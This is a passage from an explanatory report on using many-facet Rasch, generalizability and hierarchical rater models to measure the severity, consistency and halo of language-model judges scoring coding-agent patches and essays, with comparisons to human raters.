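Analyzing two groups of raters separately can hide a difference in their severity for the same reason. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fitted one facet model to human raters of text summaries and another to language-model raters. If an analyst sets the average severity to 0 in each of two such models, the average human and the average language model both get a 0, however much harsher one group is. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, avoided this when comparing nine language models with human raters of hate speech. They first estimated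 the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question from human ratings, then held those values fixed while estimating the language models' severities. For code, anchors with trusted outcomes can serve the same purpose, as the section on correcting scores explains.

### Why judges have to share work

Suppose that a team replaces its coding agent and its judge on the same day. The old judge scored only the old agent's patches, and they averaged 1.50. The new judge has scored only the new agent's patches, and they average 2.22. To keep things simple, assume that all patches from one agent have the same quality and that the thresholds are the ones used above. At least three explanations fit:

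| Explanation | Old agent's quality | Old judge's severity | New agent's quality | New judge's severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The old judge was stricter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The old agent was weaker | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The old agent was better, but its judge was very strict | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, quality minus severity is 0 for the old pair and 1 for the new pair, so all three explanations predict the same averages and the same shares of 0s, 1s, 2s and 3s. More scores of the same kind would not help to choose between them. A team that concludes from the averages that the new agent is better has unknowingly chosen the middle row, because comparing raw scores treats all judges as equally severe (Winsteps, *Subset detection = Yes*).

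The solution is to have the new judge grade some of the old patches. If it gives them 2.22 on average, the two agents are equally good and the old judge was stricter. If it gives them 1.50, the old agent was weaker, and if it gives them 2.67, the old agent was better.

Measurement researchers call data without such links disconnected. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, all the estimates in one disconnected group can shift together relative to the other group without changing how well the model fits. Standard errors and fit statistics still look normal. Linacre's program, Facets, checks for missing links separately and lists the groups it finds.

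Links can be indirect. If judges A and B share some patches and B and C share others, A and C can be compared too. In the German exam, most essays had two raters, and one rater also scored two of the essays scored by each of the other 17. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups that could not be compared with each other.

Very few scores are enough to link the judges on a panel. Linacre's *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a plan that needs only 96 ratings, 8% of the full set, with each essay graded once. The examinees link the judges because each examinee wrote several essays and different judges graded them. The same could work for code if the aim is to measure agents and each agent's patches go to several judges. With so few ratings, however, the estimates are imprecise. Language-model judges are usually cheap enough for every judge to grade every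 patch, so missing links are mostly a problem in old logs.

A team that can't collect more scores can connect the groups only by making an assumption. If it assigned patches to judges at random, it can assume that each judge received patches of about the same average quality. This assumption would not work for the team in the example, because each judge saw a different agent's work.

### Checking the fit

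Once the program has its estimates, it can compare every score with the prediction. The standardized residual measures the surprise:

standardized residual = (score − predicted average) / standard deviation of the predicted scores

For the lenient judge and the patch of quality 1, the predicted average score is 2.22 and the standard deviation is 0.77. The standardized residual is about 1.0 for a score of 3 and −2.9 for a score of 0. Analysts usually regard values above 2 or below −2 as unexpected.

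Two statistics summarize a judge's residuals. Outfit is the average of the squared standardized residuals. Infit gives more weight to scores that were hard to predict:

infit = sum of (score − predicted average)² / sum of the predicted variances

A judge's infit and outfit mean-squares should both be about 1. Higher values mean the judge's scores vary more than the facet model expects, and lower values mean they vary less. Linacre accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer a narrower range of about 0.7 to 1.3.

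Outfit reacts much more strongly than infit does to a single odd score. Suppose the lenient judge grades 99 patches of quality 1 with exactly as much variation as the facet model predicts, then gives a 0 to an excellent patch of quality 4. That score's squared residual is about 180, which raises the judge's outfit from 1 to 2.8, far outside the accepted range, but raises its infit only to 1.15. A high infit usually means a judge is inconsistent across much of its work.

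The raters in the German exam had infit values between 0.75 and 1.39, and 5.1% of all scores had residuals of 2 or more in size, about what would be expected by chance. But the raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the range of the examinees' abilities. Raters can fit the model well and still differ greatly in severity, because the model accounts for severity before computing the residuals.

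Low values can indicate central tendency, halo, or raters who copy each other. High values are harder to interpret. The surprising 0 in the example might be a mistake, or the judge might have found a serious bug that every other judge missed. The judges in Farrag's experiment often had good reason to reject supposedly correct programs, so it makes sense to read the code behind a large residual before attributing it to the judge's error.

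### When a judge does not fit

When scores fit a model poorly, most statisticians would look for a better model, but followers of Rasch keep the model and investigate the scores. According to Winsteps, they believe scores that do not fit give a distorted picture of the quality being measured, though these scores may also reveal something important, such as a faulty scoring key. Sachdeva and Boudol adopt this position for language-model raters and treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept being measured.

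A facet model has a property called invariance, which means a comparison between two patches doesn't depend on which judge made it. For example, patches with qualities of 1 and −1 are two logits apart for every judge. This no longer holds if some judges respond to quality more strongly than others, because the same two patches may then be two logits apart for one judge and one logit apart for another.

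But real judges may well differ in this way. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, therefore give each rater a consistency, which multiplies the whole right-hand side. (Their full model also has a multiplier for each task and separate thresholds for each rater.)

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = consistency × (quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k)

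When the consistency is 1, this is the ordinary facet model, and when it is 0, the judge's scores don't depend on the quality of the code. With the thresholds used above, a judge with a severity of 0 and a consistency of 1 gives a patch of quality 1 an average of 2.22 and a patch of quality −1 an average of 0.78. If its consistency is 0.5, the averages are 1.98 and 1.02. Reducing the consistency lowers the good patch's average and raises the bad one's, which no change in severity could do.

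Uto and Ueno tested the looser model on simulated scores from ten raters for 30 examinees on five tasks. They made some raters erratic by replacing half of their scores with random ones, then measured how far the estimated abilities were from the true ones. When 60% of the raters were erratic, the typical error was 0.18 standard deviations with the looser model and 0.26 with a facet model that had separate thresholds for each rater but no consistency term. When 20% were erratic, the errors were 0.13 and 0.15. The looser model had no advantage when 20% of the raters overused a few categories without being erratic, because the facet model's thresholds already accounted for that. Extra parameters help only if they remove more error than they add by leaving less data to estimate each one.

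Researchers have begun to use similar models for language-model judges. *AGORA* (2026) gives each judge its own reliability and its own thresholds, so scores from an unreliable judge count for less. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that a judge using only three of five scores yields two thresholds instead of four, which makes its parameters hard to compare with those of other judges.

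Among the newest models, *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also lets a rater's severity differ from one subject to the next and lets a score depend on the subject rated just before. The dependence on order should matter little when a judge grades each patch in a fresh context, but it could matter when a judge reads several patches in one prompt. Severity that depends on who wrote the code is a much bigger concern, as when a judge favours its own or a related model's code.

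The strict Rasch position makes sense for choosing judges, because a team can respond to a bad fit by rewriting the judge's prompt or replacing the judge. If the team already has the scores and cannot collect new ones, it makes more sense to give erratic judges less weight. All these models measure consistency against the panel's own scores, so if most of the judges make the same mistake, the one judge that gets it right will look unreliable and lose influence.

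### Repeated calls are not new judges

The formula assumes that once we know the quality, the difficulty, the severity and the thresholds, knowing one score doesn't help us predict another. This assumption is called local independence, and repeated calls to the same judge violate it.

If the lenient judge scores the example patch once, and we already know the judge's severity and the thresholds, the standard error of the patch's quality is about 1.29 logits. Four independent scores would halve it to 0.65, and a hundred would reduce it to 0.13. But a judge that misreads the patch once will probably misread it again, and the judge in Raghavendra and colleagues' repeated gradings seldom changed its answers. A program that counts repeated answers as independent will overstate the precision of its quality estimate, because the repeated answers add little information to the first.

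One remedy is to combine the repeated scores into a single score, such as the median, before fitting the model. The separate scores can still be used to measure the judge's random error.

In *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, Linacre distinguishes between raters who act as independent experts, each with their own view, and raters who act as scoring machines that should all produce the same score. The facet model is meant for independent experts. With scoring machines, additional ratings of the same work provide no new information about the person being measured. Repeated calls to one judge are close to the scoring machine case, while judges built on different models fall somewhere between the two, since they can also share errors.

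### Measuring the agent through its patches

Independence also fails, even with excellent judges, when the aim is to measure an agent rather than a single patch. An agent of middling ability sometimes writes a very good patch. Ten judges may all rightly give that patch a high score, but their scores all reflect the same lucky success. A facet model with a term for the agent's ability but none for the individual patch will count it as ten successes.

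Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, describe the same problem in school exams. As the number of raters grows, the facet model's estimate of a student's ability appears to become infinitely precise, although the student has answered no more questions. Their hierarchical rater model divides the process into two stages:

1. The ability of the student and the difficulty of the question determine an ideal rating, which is the score that a perfect rater would give to that answer. Nobody observes it directly.
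2. Each rater's actual score scatters around the ideal rating. A rater's bias shifts the scores up or down, and a rater's variability determines how widely they spread.

When the model is applied to code, the agent replaces the student and the patch replaces the answer. Adding judges can make the estimate of a patch's ideal rating more precise, but it cannot make the estimate of the agent's ability more precise than it would be if the ideal ratings were known.

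Patz and colleagues fitted the model to a mathematics exam in Florida. One rater had a bias of −0.25 points and a variability of 0.72. When an answer deserves a 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, such a rater gives it a 2 only about 52% of the time, a 1 about 32% of the time, and a 3 about 12% of the time. Two other raters had variabilities of about 0.05 and almost always gave the score an answer deserved.

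Patz and colleagues also compared the facet model with the hierarchical model on simulated scores for 500 examinees, with three ratings for each of five answers. For an examinee in the middle of the range, the facet model's 95% interval was 1.26 logits wide and the hierarchical model's was 2.18, and both contained the true value. For the best examinee, whose true ability was 6.03, the facet model's interval of 1.98 to 3.78 missed the true value, while the hierarchical model's interval of 1.89 to 6.12 contained it. The comparison favours the hierarchical model because it was used to generate the data, but it still shows that a facet model's intervals can be much too narrow when several raters score the same few answers.

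The hierarchical model also has weaknesses. Linacre objects that it treats raw scores as evenly spaced and handles the ends of the scale badly, which makes lenient raters look more lenient than they are. Uto and Ueno note that it needs an ideal rating for every piece of work, so the number of unknowns grows quickly. Mignemi and colleagues keep the facet model's structure and add a term for how each subject did on each item, which also stops extra raters from making the estimates look more precise than they are. With either approach, a team that wants a more certain comparison of two coding agents will eventually need to add tasks, not just more judges for the same patches.

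## Severity in panels of human and model raters

A facet model can estimate how severe each judge is, but only data can show whether real judges differ enough to matter. Most studies that place people and language models on one severity scale used essays or social media comments. They report large differences in severity between models, but also raise doubts about whether a model has a fixed severity.

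### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, audited twelve language models as essay graders. All twelve scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven also scored 1,400 English school essays from a public collection called ASAP; the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

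An ENEM essay can earn 200 points on each of five criteria, for a total of 1,000. The human reference is the score that each essay received on the website where the student submitted it for correction. The results for seven of the judges show how little severity has to do with correlation:

| Judge | Brazilian essays: average difference from the human score, in points | Brazilian essays: correlation with the human score | English essays: average difference from the human score, as a share of the scale |
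| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4% |

Llama 3.3 was the only one of the twelve judges that scored the Brazilian essays higher than the human reference. Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 219 points lower than Llama on average, a difference of 2.72 logits. This is about 44 points per criterion, slightly more than one 40-point step on the scoring scale. Yet the two judges' scores correlate almost equally well with the human scores. All twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference in severity.

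Two trained raters independently scored each of the English essays. Across the four sets of these essays, the two raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while those of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. The extremes of eleven judges will tend to lie further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' standard deviation was 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

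That ratio depends heavily on which human raters the models are compared with. The 18 human raters in the German exam spanned 4.64 logits, more than the twelve model judges did on the Brazilian essays. Logits from two different exams aren't strictly comparable, but the models look extreme mainly next to human raters who agree closely with each other.

The facet model added little to this audit because every judge scored every essay, and the raw averages put the judges in the same order as the model did. The model also fitted poorly. Infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, so the scores varied much less than independent ratings should. Sunkavalli therefore treated the model as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against the raw scores.

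Severity did not clearly matter for choosing between judges. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's severity offset and ranked the judges again by their agreement with humans. Some judges with adjacent ranks swapped places, but no swap was larger than chance could produce. The test could have detected only fairly large reversals.

### Severity that moves

Llama 3.3 was 30 points too generous in Portuguese and far too strict in English. Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge of the Brazilian essays but was in the middle of the panel on the English ones. The two collections differ in language, rubric, age group and type of essay, so the data cannot show which of these caused the change.

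Sunkavalli did isolate the effect of the rubric. On the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed the judges' severity by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the rubric left the judges' order of severity nearly unchanged in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it more in English (0.56). In some of the English sets, severity also depended on the quality of the essay.

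Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, whereas Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. Sunkavalli compared five such pairs and found differences larger than chance would explain in all five, but the newer versions were not consistently harsher or more lenient. If a team upgrades its judge halfway through a comparison of coding agents, a shift like this could be mistaken for a change in the agents.

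Sunkavalli measured the severity of a particular model version, using a particular rubric, on a particular kind of essay, and "the severity of Sonnet 4.6" is shorthand for that.

### Why repeated scoring does not correct a judge

Severity is only one reason why scores differ. Generalizability theory, another tool from educational measurement, splits the variance in scores by source, such as raters or tasks, so that the sources can be compared. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) describes its two steps. A generalizability study estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. A decision study uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be under a different plan, for example with more raters.

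For the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found these parts:

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The judge's share is severity. The judge-by-essay share comes from a judge consistently scoring a particular essay higher or lower than the other judges do, beyond what its usual severity explains. Repetition covers only what changes when the same judge scores the same essay again. The exact shares depend on the sample. Sunkavalli chose essays from across the whole range of human scores, so the essay share differs from what it would be in an ordinary batch.

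The usual measure of a judge's self-consistency over k repetitions, called dependability, uses only two of these parts:

dependability = essay variance / (essay variance + repetition variance / k)

With the average values in the table, one call gives 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877) = 0.88, and the mean of three calls gives 0.96. These values vary by judge because some judges are much noisier than others. Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80, a common target, with one call, and the other three needed two.

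The formula includes neither the judge's severity nor its judge-by-essay variance, so a judge that is 189 points too harsh can reach a dependability of nearly 1. More calls will bring its average closer to a score 189 points too low.

The table also allows a small decision study. Suppose that the target is the score an essay would get from the average of a very large panel of similar judges. One call to one randomly chosen judge misses this target by all the parts that involve the judge, plus repetition:

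4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877 = 9,641

The typical error is the square root of this, about 98 points. Calling the same judge four times divides only the last part by four and leaves an error of about 91 points. For the same money, calling four different judges once each divides every part by four and leaves an error of about 49 points.

The target is still only the panel's own average, and the twelve judges scored the Brazilian essays an average of about 88 points below the human reference. Adding more judges like them would not close that gap.

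Sunkavalli also tested accuracy directly on the English essays, using the disagreement between the two trained raters as the benchmark. The best judge, averaged over three calls, had a typical error below the benchmark on one of the four sets (2.63 points against 2.74). Its error was above the benchmark on the other three, once by a wide margin (3.54 against 1.88).

Much of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 0, scores varied less between calls and one judge became completely deterministic, but the judges' severity barely changed. No judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

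Public rankings of language models that rely on judges have the same problem. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, point out that more comparisons narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate without reducing the bias. They reanalyzed GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers, with added terms for the position of an answer, its length and the family of the model that wrote it. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the old one, so it reversed roughly one pair of models in ten. They had no outside reference to show which ranking was better.

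### Nine models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine language models on a scale derived from the ratings of 11,143 people, who answered ten questions about social media comments, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. To compare the models' severity with people's, they used 70 comments with more than 200 human ratings each.

All nine models were less severe than the median human, which here means they were stricter about the comments and quicker to call them hateful. In a facet model, a more severe rater is less likely to give the next higher score, and a higher score on this scale means a more hateful comment. The result does not contradict Sunkavalli's harsh essay graders, because the essay scale runs in the opposite direction.

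The same confusion could easily arise with code. If judges rate the risk of a change from 1 to 10, a judge that is "severe" in the facet model's sense rarely gives high risk ratings, so it lets more changes through.

Sachdeva and Boudol then ran 33 models on the 70 comments and compared severity with a general index of capability. The correlation was 0.52, with more capable models tending to be less likely to flag a comment. Capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in severity, and models from the same company sometimes differed greatly in severity. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods, reasoning or finer judgement might explain the trend, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

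Asking the ten questions in reverse order, with genocide first, made most of the nine models less likely to flag content. The effect was statistically significant only for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing the next higher answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. The largest shift, about 0.61 logits for GPT-OSS 120B, would lower a 50% chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers to 35%.

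Giving each model a single severity also hid differences between the questions. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the model's severity differed significantly from its overall severity. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech, but tended to be more reluctant than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. Their severity also varied with the group the comment attacked, and all nine models applied a lower threshold to comments about Muslims.

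### When experts are the lenient ones

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, fitted one facet model to two human experts and ten language models. All twelve scored the same 120 Chinese essays, written by 30 American college students, on a scale from 0 to 6. The program set the average severity of the whole panel to 0. Because the humans and the models share one analysis, the zero can be moved to the average of the two experts by adding about 0.5 to every value:

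| Rater | Severity with the panel's average at 0 | Severity with the experts' average at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert 2 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | 0.21 |
| Human expert 1 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.76 |

Jiao and colleagues call ChatGPT 4 the most neutral rater, but it is neutral only relative to a panel of twelve raters, ten of them language models. It was half a logit stricter than the experts. All ten models were stricter than the experts' average, both on these overall scores and on the combined scores for separate criteria.

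How much stricter the models were than the experts depends on which expert they are compared with. The two experts were 0.61 logits apart on the overall scores. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude were more lenient than expert 1, but most of the models were at least slightly stricter. These differences are somewhat surprising because expert 1 had prepared the instructions and scored examples for the models.

The sample is small, and most of these models are now two or more generations old. In the journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), Jiao, Song and Lee warn against using the results to rank models. Song and colleagues likewise found that the human raters gave higher and more consistent scores, but their paper on generalizability theory used the same exam and most of the same models, so the two papers should count as little more than one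 piece of evidence.

By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026), a conference paper that used Rasch analysis on scores from a school English assessment, found that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity. But the model was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions, so the overall match could come from two errors that cancel out.

Jiao and colleagues' data contain a similar split. DeepSeek V3 was 0.14 logits stricter than the experts' average on whether the student completed the task, but 1.23 logits stricter on language use.

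These results conflict less than they seem to. The model that matched one expert might well have differed from another. The studies also used different models, instructions and essays, all of which affected severity in Sunkavalli's audit. Language models were generally stricter than people in the essay panels, but that is no basis for predicting how a particular judge will behave.

### What carries over to code

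No published study appears to have fitted a facet model to coding agents' patches with both human and model raters. The closest use of the method is in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, by Shin, Li and colleagues. Two experts rated 249 answers that a chatbot gave to students in a C++ course, marking yes or no on each of five criteria. The experts first trained together and discussed a set of 20 answers. Their severities were practically identical, at −0.036 and +0.036.

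No language model rated anything in that study, and the material was advice about code. Some of its other estimates are hard to believe. The experts said yes least often on whether the chatbot gave relevant guidance (about 40% of answers), yet the model estimates that criterion to be much easier than identifying the student's mistake, which got a yes for about 52%. When the same raters judge every answer, a facet model should estimate the criterion with the fewest yeses to be the most difficult. The two severity estimates do agree with the raw rates.

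*A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025) provides better evidence on model graders, although the code they graded was written by students. Eighteen models graded 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course as incorrect (0 points), almost correct (0.5) or correct (1). Jukiewicz compared averages and correlations instead of fitting a facet model, but every model graded the same answers, so the averages directly rank the models by severity. They ranged from 0.290 for GPT-4.1 nano, the most severe model, to 0.608 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most lenient. The gap is 32% of the scale, close to the largest that Sunkavalli found for English essays. The teachers were more lenient than all 18 models.

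The direction was the opposite for agents' patches in one study at Google. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) collected 115 patches that an agent wrote for 48 bugs. All the patches made the failing test pass. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each patch was a valid fix, using a shared list of requirements for each bug. The people discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a verdict.

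Gemini accepted 93% of the patches that the human raters accepted, but they judged only 65% of the patches it accepted to be valid. Together with the reported level of agreement, these figures imply that Gemini accepted about 63 patches and the human raters about 44, and that Gemini's false acceptance rate was roughly 30%. Gemini was clearly more lenient than the human raters here.

Models thus seem to differ in severity about as much when they grade code as when they grade essays, but not in which models are stricter. Cuadron and Gupta's results are consistent with this, since their Claude judges were lenient and their GPT judges were strict.

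One likely reason is that a judge can be lenient on code either because its standard is low or because it misses bugs. Two people who give an essay different scores have usually read the same sentences and disagree about their worth, but a judge with a very strict standard may still pass a bad patch because it missed the bug. A facet model gives both kinds of lenient judge a low severity. Shen and colleagues' judges seemed to be lenient because they missed defects, since more effort helped them find them. Sunkavalli's audit could hardly have shown this, because it capped each answer at 100 tokens, which left no room for written reasoning before the score.

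The warning about repetition should also apply to code. Raghavendra and colleagues' judge seldom changed its answers, so averaging repeated ratings would have removed little noise. A bug that a judge misses every time is the same kind of stable error as the judge-by-essay part of Sunkavalli's table.

Human ratings of patches can vary with the rater and with the list of requirements the rater uses. Before their main experiment, Shi and colleagues had three of their own team judge 52 patches, each using lists they had written themselves. The raters' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Among other things, they disagreed about the root cause of a bug and whether unnecessary changes were acceptable. When raters judged the patches again using a colleague's lists, the kappa between their own first and second verdicts was only 0.35 to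 0.49. Three new raters who shared one carefully written list for each bug reached 0.66.

These findings come from a small number of people and only five bugs, but they matter for any attempt to put humans and model judges on one scale. If each reviewer has their own idea of what the fix must do, a facet model will treat part of the resulting disagreement as severity and the rest as noise. Reviewers therefore need a shared list of requirements before their ratings can be put on a common scale.

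After that, the main expense is human time. Sunkavalli's 110,571 model calls cost about $460, though judges that explore a codebase and run tests would cost far more per verdict. The human raters would need to grade only enough of the same patches as the judges to link the two sets of ratings.

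## Halo across rubric criteria

Suppose a judge scores a patch from 0 to 3 on correctness, readability, security and scope. The patch fixes a login bug, uses clear names and changes only one file. But it also builds a database query from whatever the user types, which lets an attacker read or change the data. A careful judge would give three high scores and a 0 for security. A judge with halo likes the patch and gives it a 2 or a 3 on everything. The security criterion is in the rubric to catch patches like this one, so halo does the most harm when a patch is good in some ways and bad in others. (The "effort halo" in the section on judge error and coding agents is a style offset tied to the code's author, not halo in this sense.)

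### True and illusory halo

Some of the similarity between scores on different criteria is real, because careful work tends to be good in several ways. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call this true halo, and they call the similarity that comes from the rater illusory halo. They describe three possible causes of illusory halo: a rater may form a general impression that affects every score, give one striking feature too much weight, or not understand how the criteria differ. The striking feature might be neat handwriting in an exam or tidy layout in code, though the code example is a guess.

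Code may have less true halo than one would expect. *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) had four older models solve 85 C# tasks each and measured the results with unit tests and automatic code analysis, without a judge. Across the 340 solutions, the share of tests passed correlated at only 0.075 with a combined quality score. However, only 16 solutions counted as failures. Such small variation in correctness limits how strongly it can correlate with anything, so the correlation could be higher in a more mixed set of patches.

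Illusory halo is easy to see when an expert's scores are available for comparison. In the invented table of judges A, B and C, the correlation between correctness and scope scores is −0.17 for the expert and 0.98 for judge B. But Eckes and Jin point out that expert ratings are often unavailable, cost extra and may contain some halo themselves. A method that needs only the judges' own scores would be more useful.

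### Why raw correlations mislead

A judge with no halo can still give highly correlated scores on two criteria. The obvious test for halo, which looks for high correlations between a judge's scores on each pair of criteria, can therefore give false positives.

Take the lenient judge from the facet model example, with a severity of 0 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, and assume that all four criteria have a difficulty of 0. Once we know a patch's quality, this judge's score on one criterion tells us nothing more about its score on another. Half of the patches have a quality of 1 and average 2.22 on each criterion. The other half have a quality of −1 and average 0.78. These averages lie 0.72 above and below the midpoint, so the variance between patches is 0.72² = 0.52. The scores also scatter around each patch's own average with a variance of 0.60. The correlation between any two criteria is therefore:

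0.52 / (0.52 + 0.60) = 0.46

If the qualities are 2 and −2 instead, the variance between patches rises to 1.36, the scatter falls to 0.30, and the correlation becomes 0.82. The judge is the same and still has no halo. The raw correlation rose because the patches now differ more in quality.

In Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders, the raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the twelve judges, while the correlation in human scores for the same essays was 0.64. Sunkavalli does not treat any of these correlations alone as evidence of halo.

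### Correlating the residuals

The solution is to remove the patch's quality first and look at what remains:

1. Fit a facet model to the scores from all the judges.
2. Compute the standardized residual of each score, as when checking a judge's fit.
3. For one judge, correlate the residuals on each pair of criteria across the patches. Four criteria make six pairs.
4. Average the six correlations.

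Here are invented residuals for one judge and four patches (a real analysis would need many more patches):

| Patch | Correctness | Readability | Security | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

On every criterion, the judge scored patch 1 higher than expected and patch 4 lower than expected. Correctness correlates at 0.8 with readability and scope, and at 0.6 with security. The other three pairs have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the average across all six pairs is 0.57. The average would be about 0 for the judge without halo in the previous example.

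Zero is the right baseline for the average correlation between residuals only if a single quality underlies all the criteria. If the four criteria are unrelated, the model's estimate of a patch's quality is roughly the average of the four, and a patch that is above its own average on one criterion must be below it on others. A perfectly accurate judge's residuals would then have an average correlation of about −0.33, and a judge with an average of 0 would have some halo. Comparing judges with each other on the same patches is therefore safer than comparing each with 0.

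A positive average doesn't always result from an error. If one judge finds a real flaw that the others missed, it may rightly lower its scores for both correctness and security.

A judge's fit statistics cannot replace this method because, according to Eckes and Jin, halo pushes them below 1 when the criteria are about equally difficult and above 1 when the difficulties vary a lot.

### A separate class for raters with halo

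Eckes and Jin use a model by Jin and Chiu that approaches the problem through the difficulty of the criteria. It sorts raters into two classes. Ordinary raters follow the usual facet model. For raters with halo, the criterion no longer matters, so its difficulty drops out of the formula. In simplified form:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − severity − general threshold_k

If high marks for scope are much rarer than high marks for readability, an ordinary rater will usually score scope lower, while a rater with halo will score the two about the same. The program estimates how likely each rater is to belong to the halo class without using expert scores, and it corrects the quality estimates for halo and severity together.

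Eckes and Jin first applied the model to the German exam with 18 raters. Only one rater looked suspicious, with a 0.74 probability of belonging to the halo class, and the standard error of 0.44 was too large to conclude anything. In a second data set, 12 raters scored essays on nine criteria, and three of them had probabilities of 0.95 or more. Adding the halo class still did not make the model fit better there, and it changed examinees' ranks by only about one place on average in each data set. Each rater in the second set had scored only about 30 essays, and most of the criteria were similar in difficulty, both of which make halo harder to detect.

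In the invented table, the expert's scores average 3.0 on all three criteria, so an ordinary rater and a rater with halo would give similar averages. The model therefore could not flag judge B's halo, no matter how many such patches the judge graded. Residual correlations are more likely to reveal it, because they depend on how scores vary from patch to patch.

### Halo that all the judges share

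Both methods compare each judge with the rest of the panel. Suppose a halo effect leads one judge out of ten to rate a patch one logit too high on all four criteria. The estimated quality of the patch rises by about 0.1 logits, and the other 0.9 stay in that judge's residuals, where they can be detected. If all ten judges have the same halo, the facet model attributes it entirely to quality, so the estimate rises by the full logit and none of the halo appears in the residuals. The same happens when there is only one judge.

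The two-class model has the same weakness. If every rater ignores the differences between criteria, the criteria's estimated difficulties come out nearly equal, and flat scores look normal. Eckes and Jin cite work by Marais and Andrich on this "common rater halo effect" and note that it can persist when each rater scores only one criterion. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an expert's scores or a security test.

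### Do judges show more halo than people?

Sunkavalli used residual correlations to measure halo in the twelve judges of the Brazilian essays. The mean was 0.264, and the values ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite. Nova 2 Lite's average was also the closest to the human reference, so a team that chose its judge by severity alone would have picked the one with the most halo.

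Sunkavalli preregistered a comparison with trained human raters, in which the judges' mean residual correlation had to exceed the human figure by more than 0.10. On two sets of English essays, the human raters' residual correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 in one set and 0.26 in the other, or 0.148 when pooled. The judges' mean was 0.116 higher than the pooled figure, narrowly exceeding the threshold, so they seemed to show more halo than people.

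But the judges and the humans had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli therefore had eleven judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the human raters, and analyzed everyone together. The result reversed:

| Essays | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

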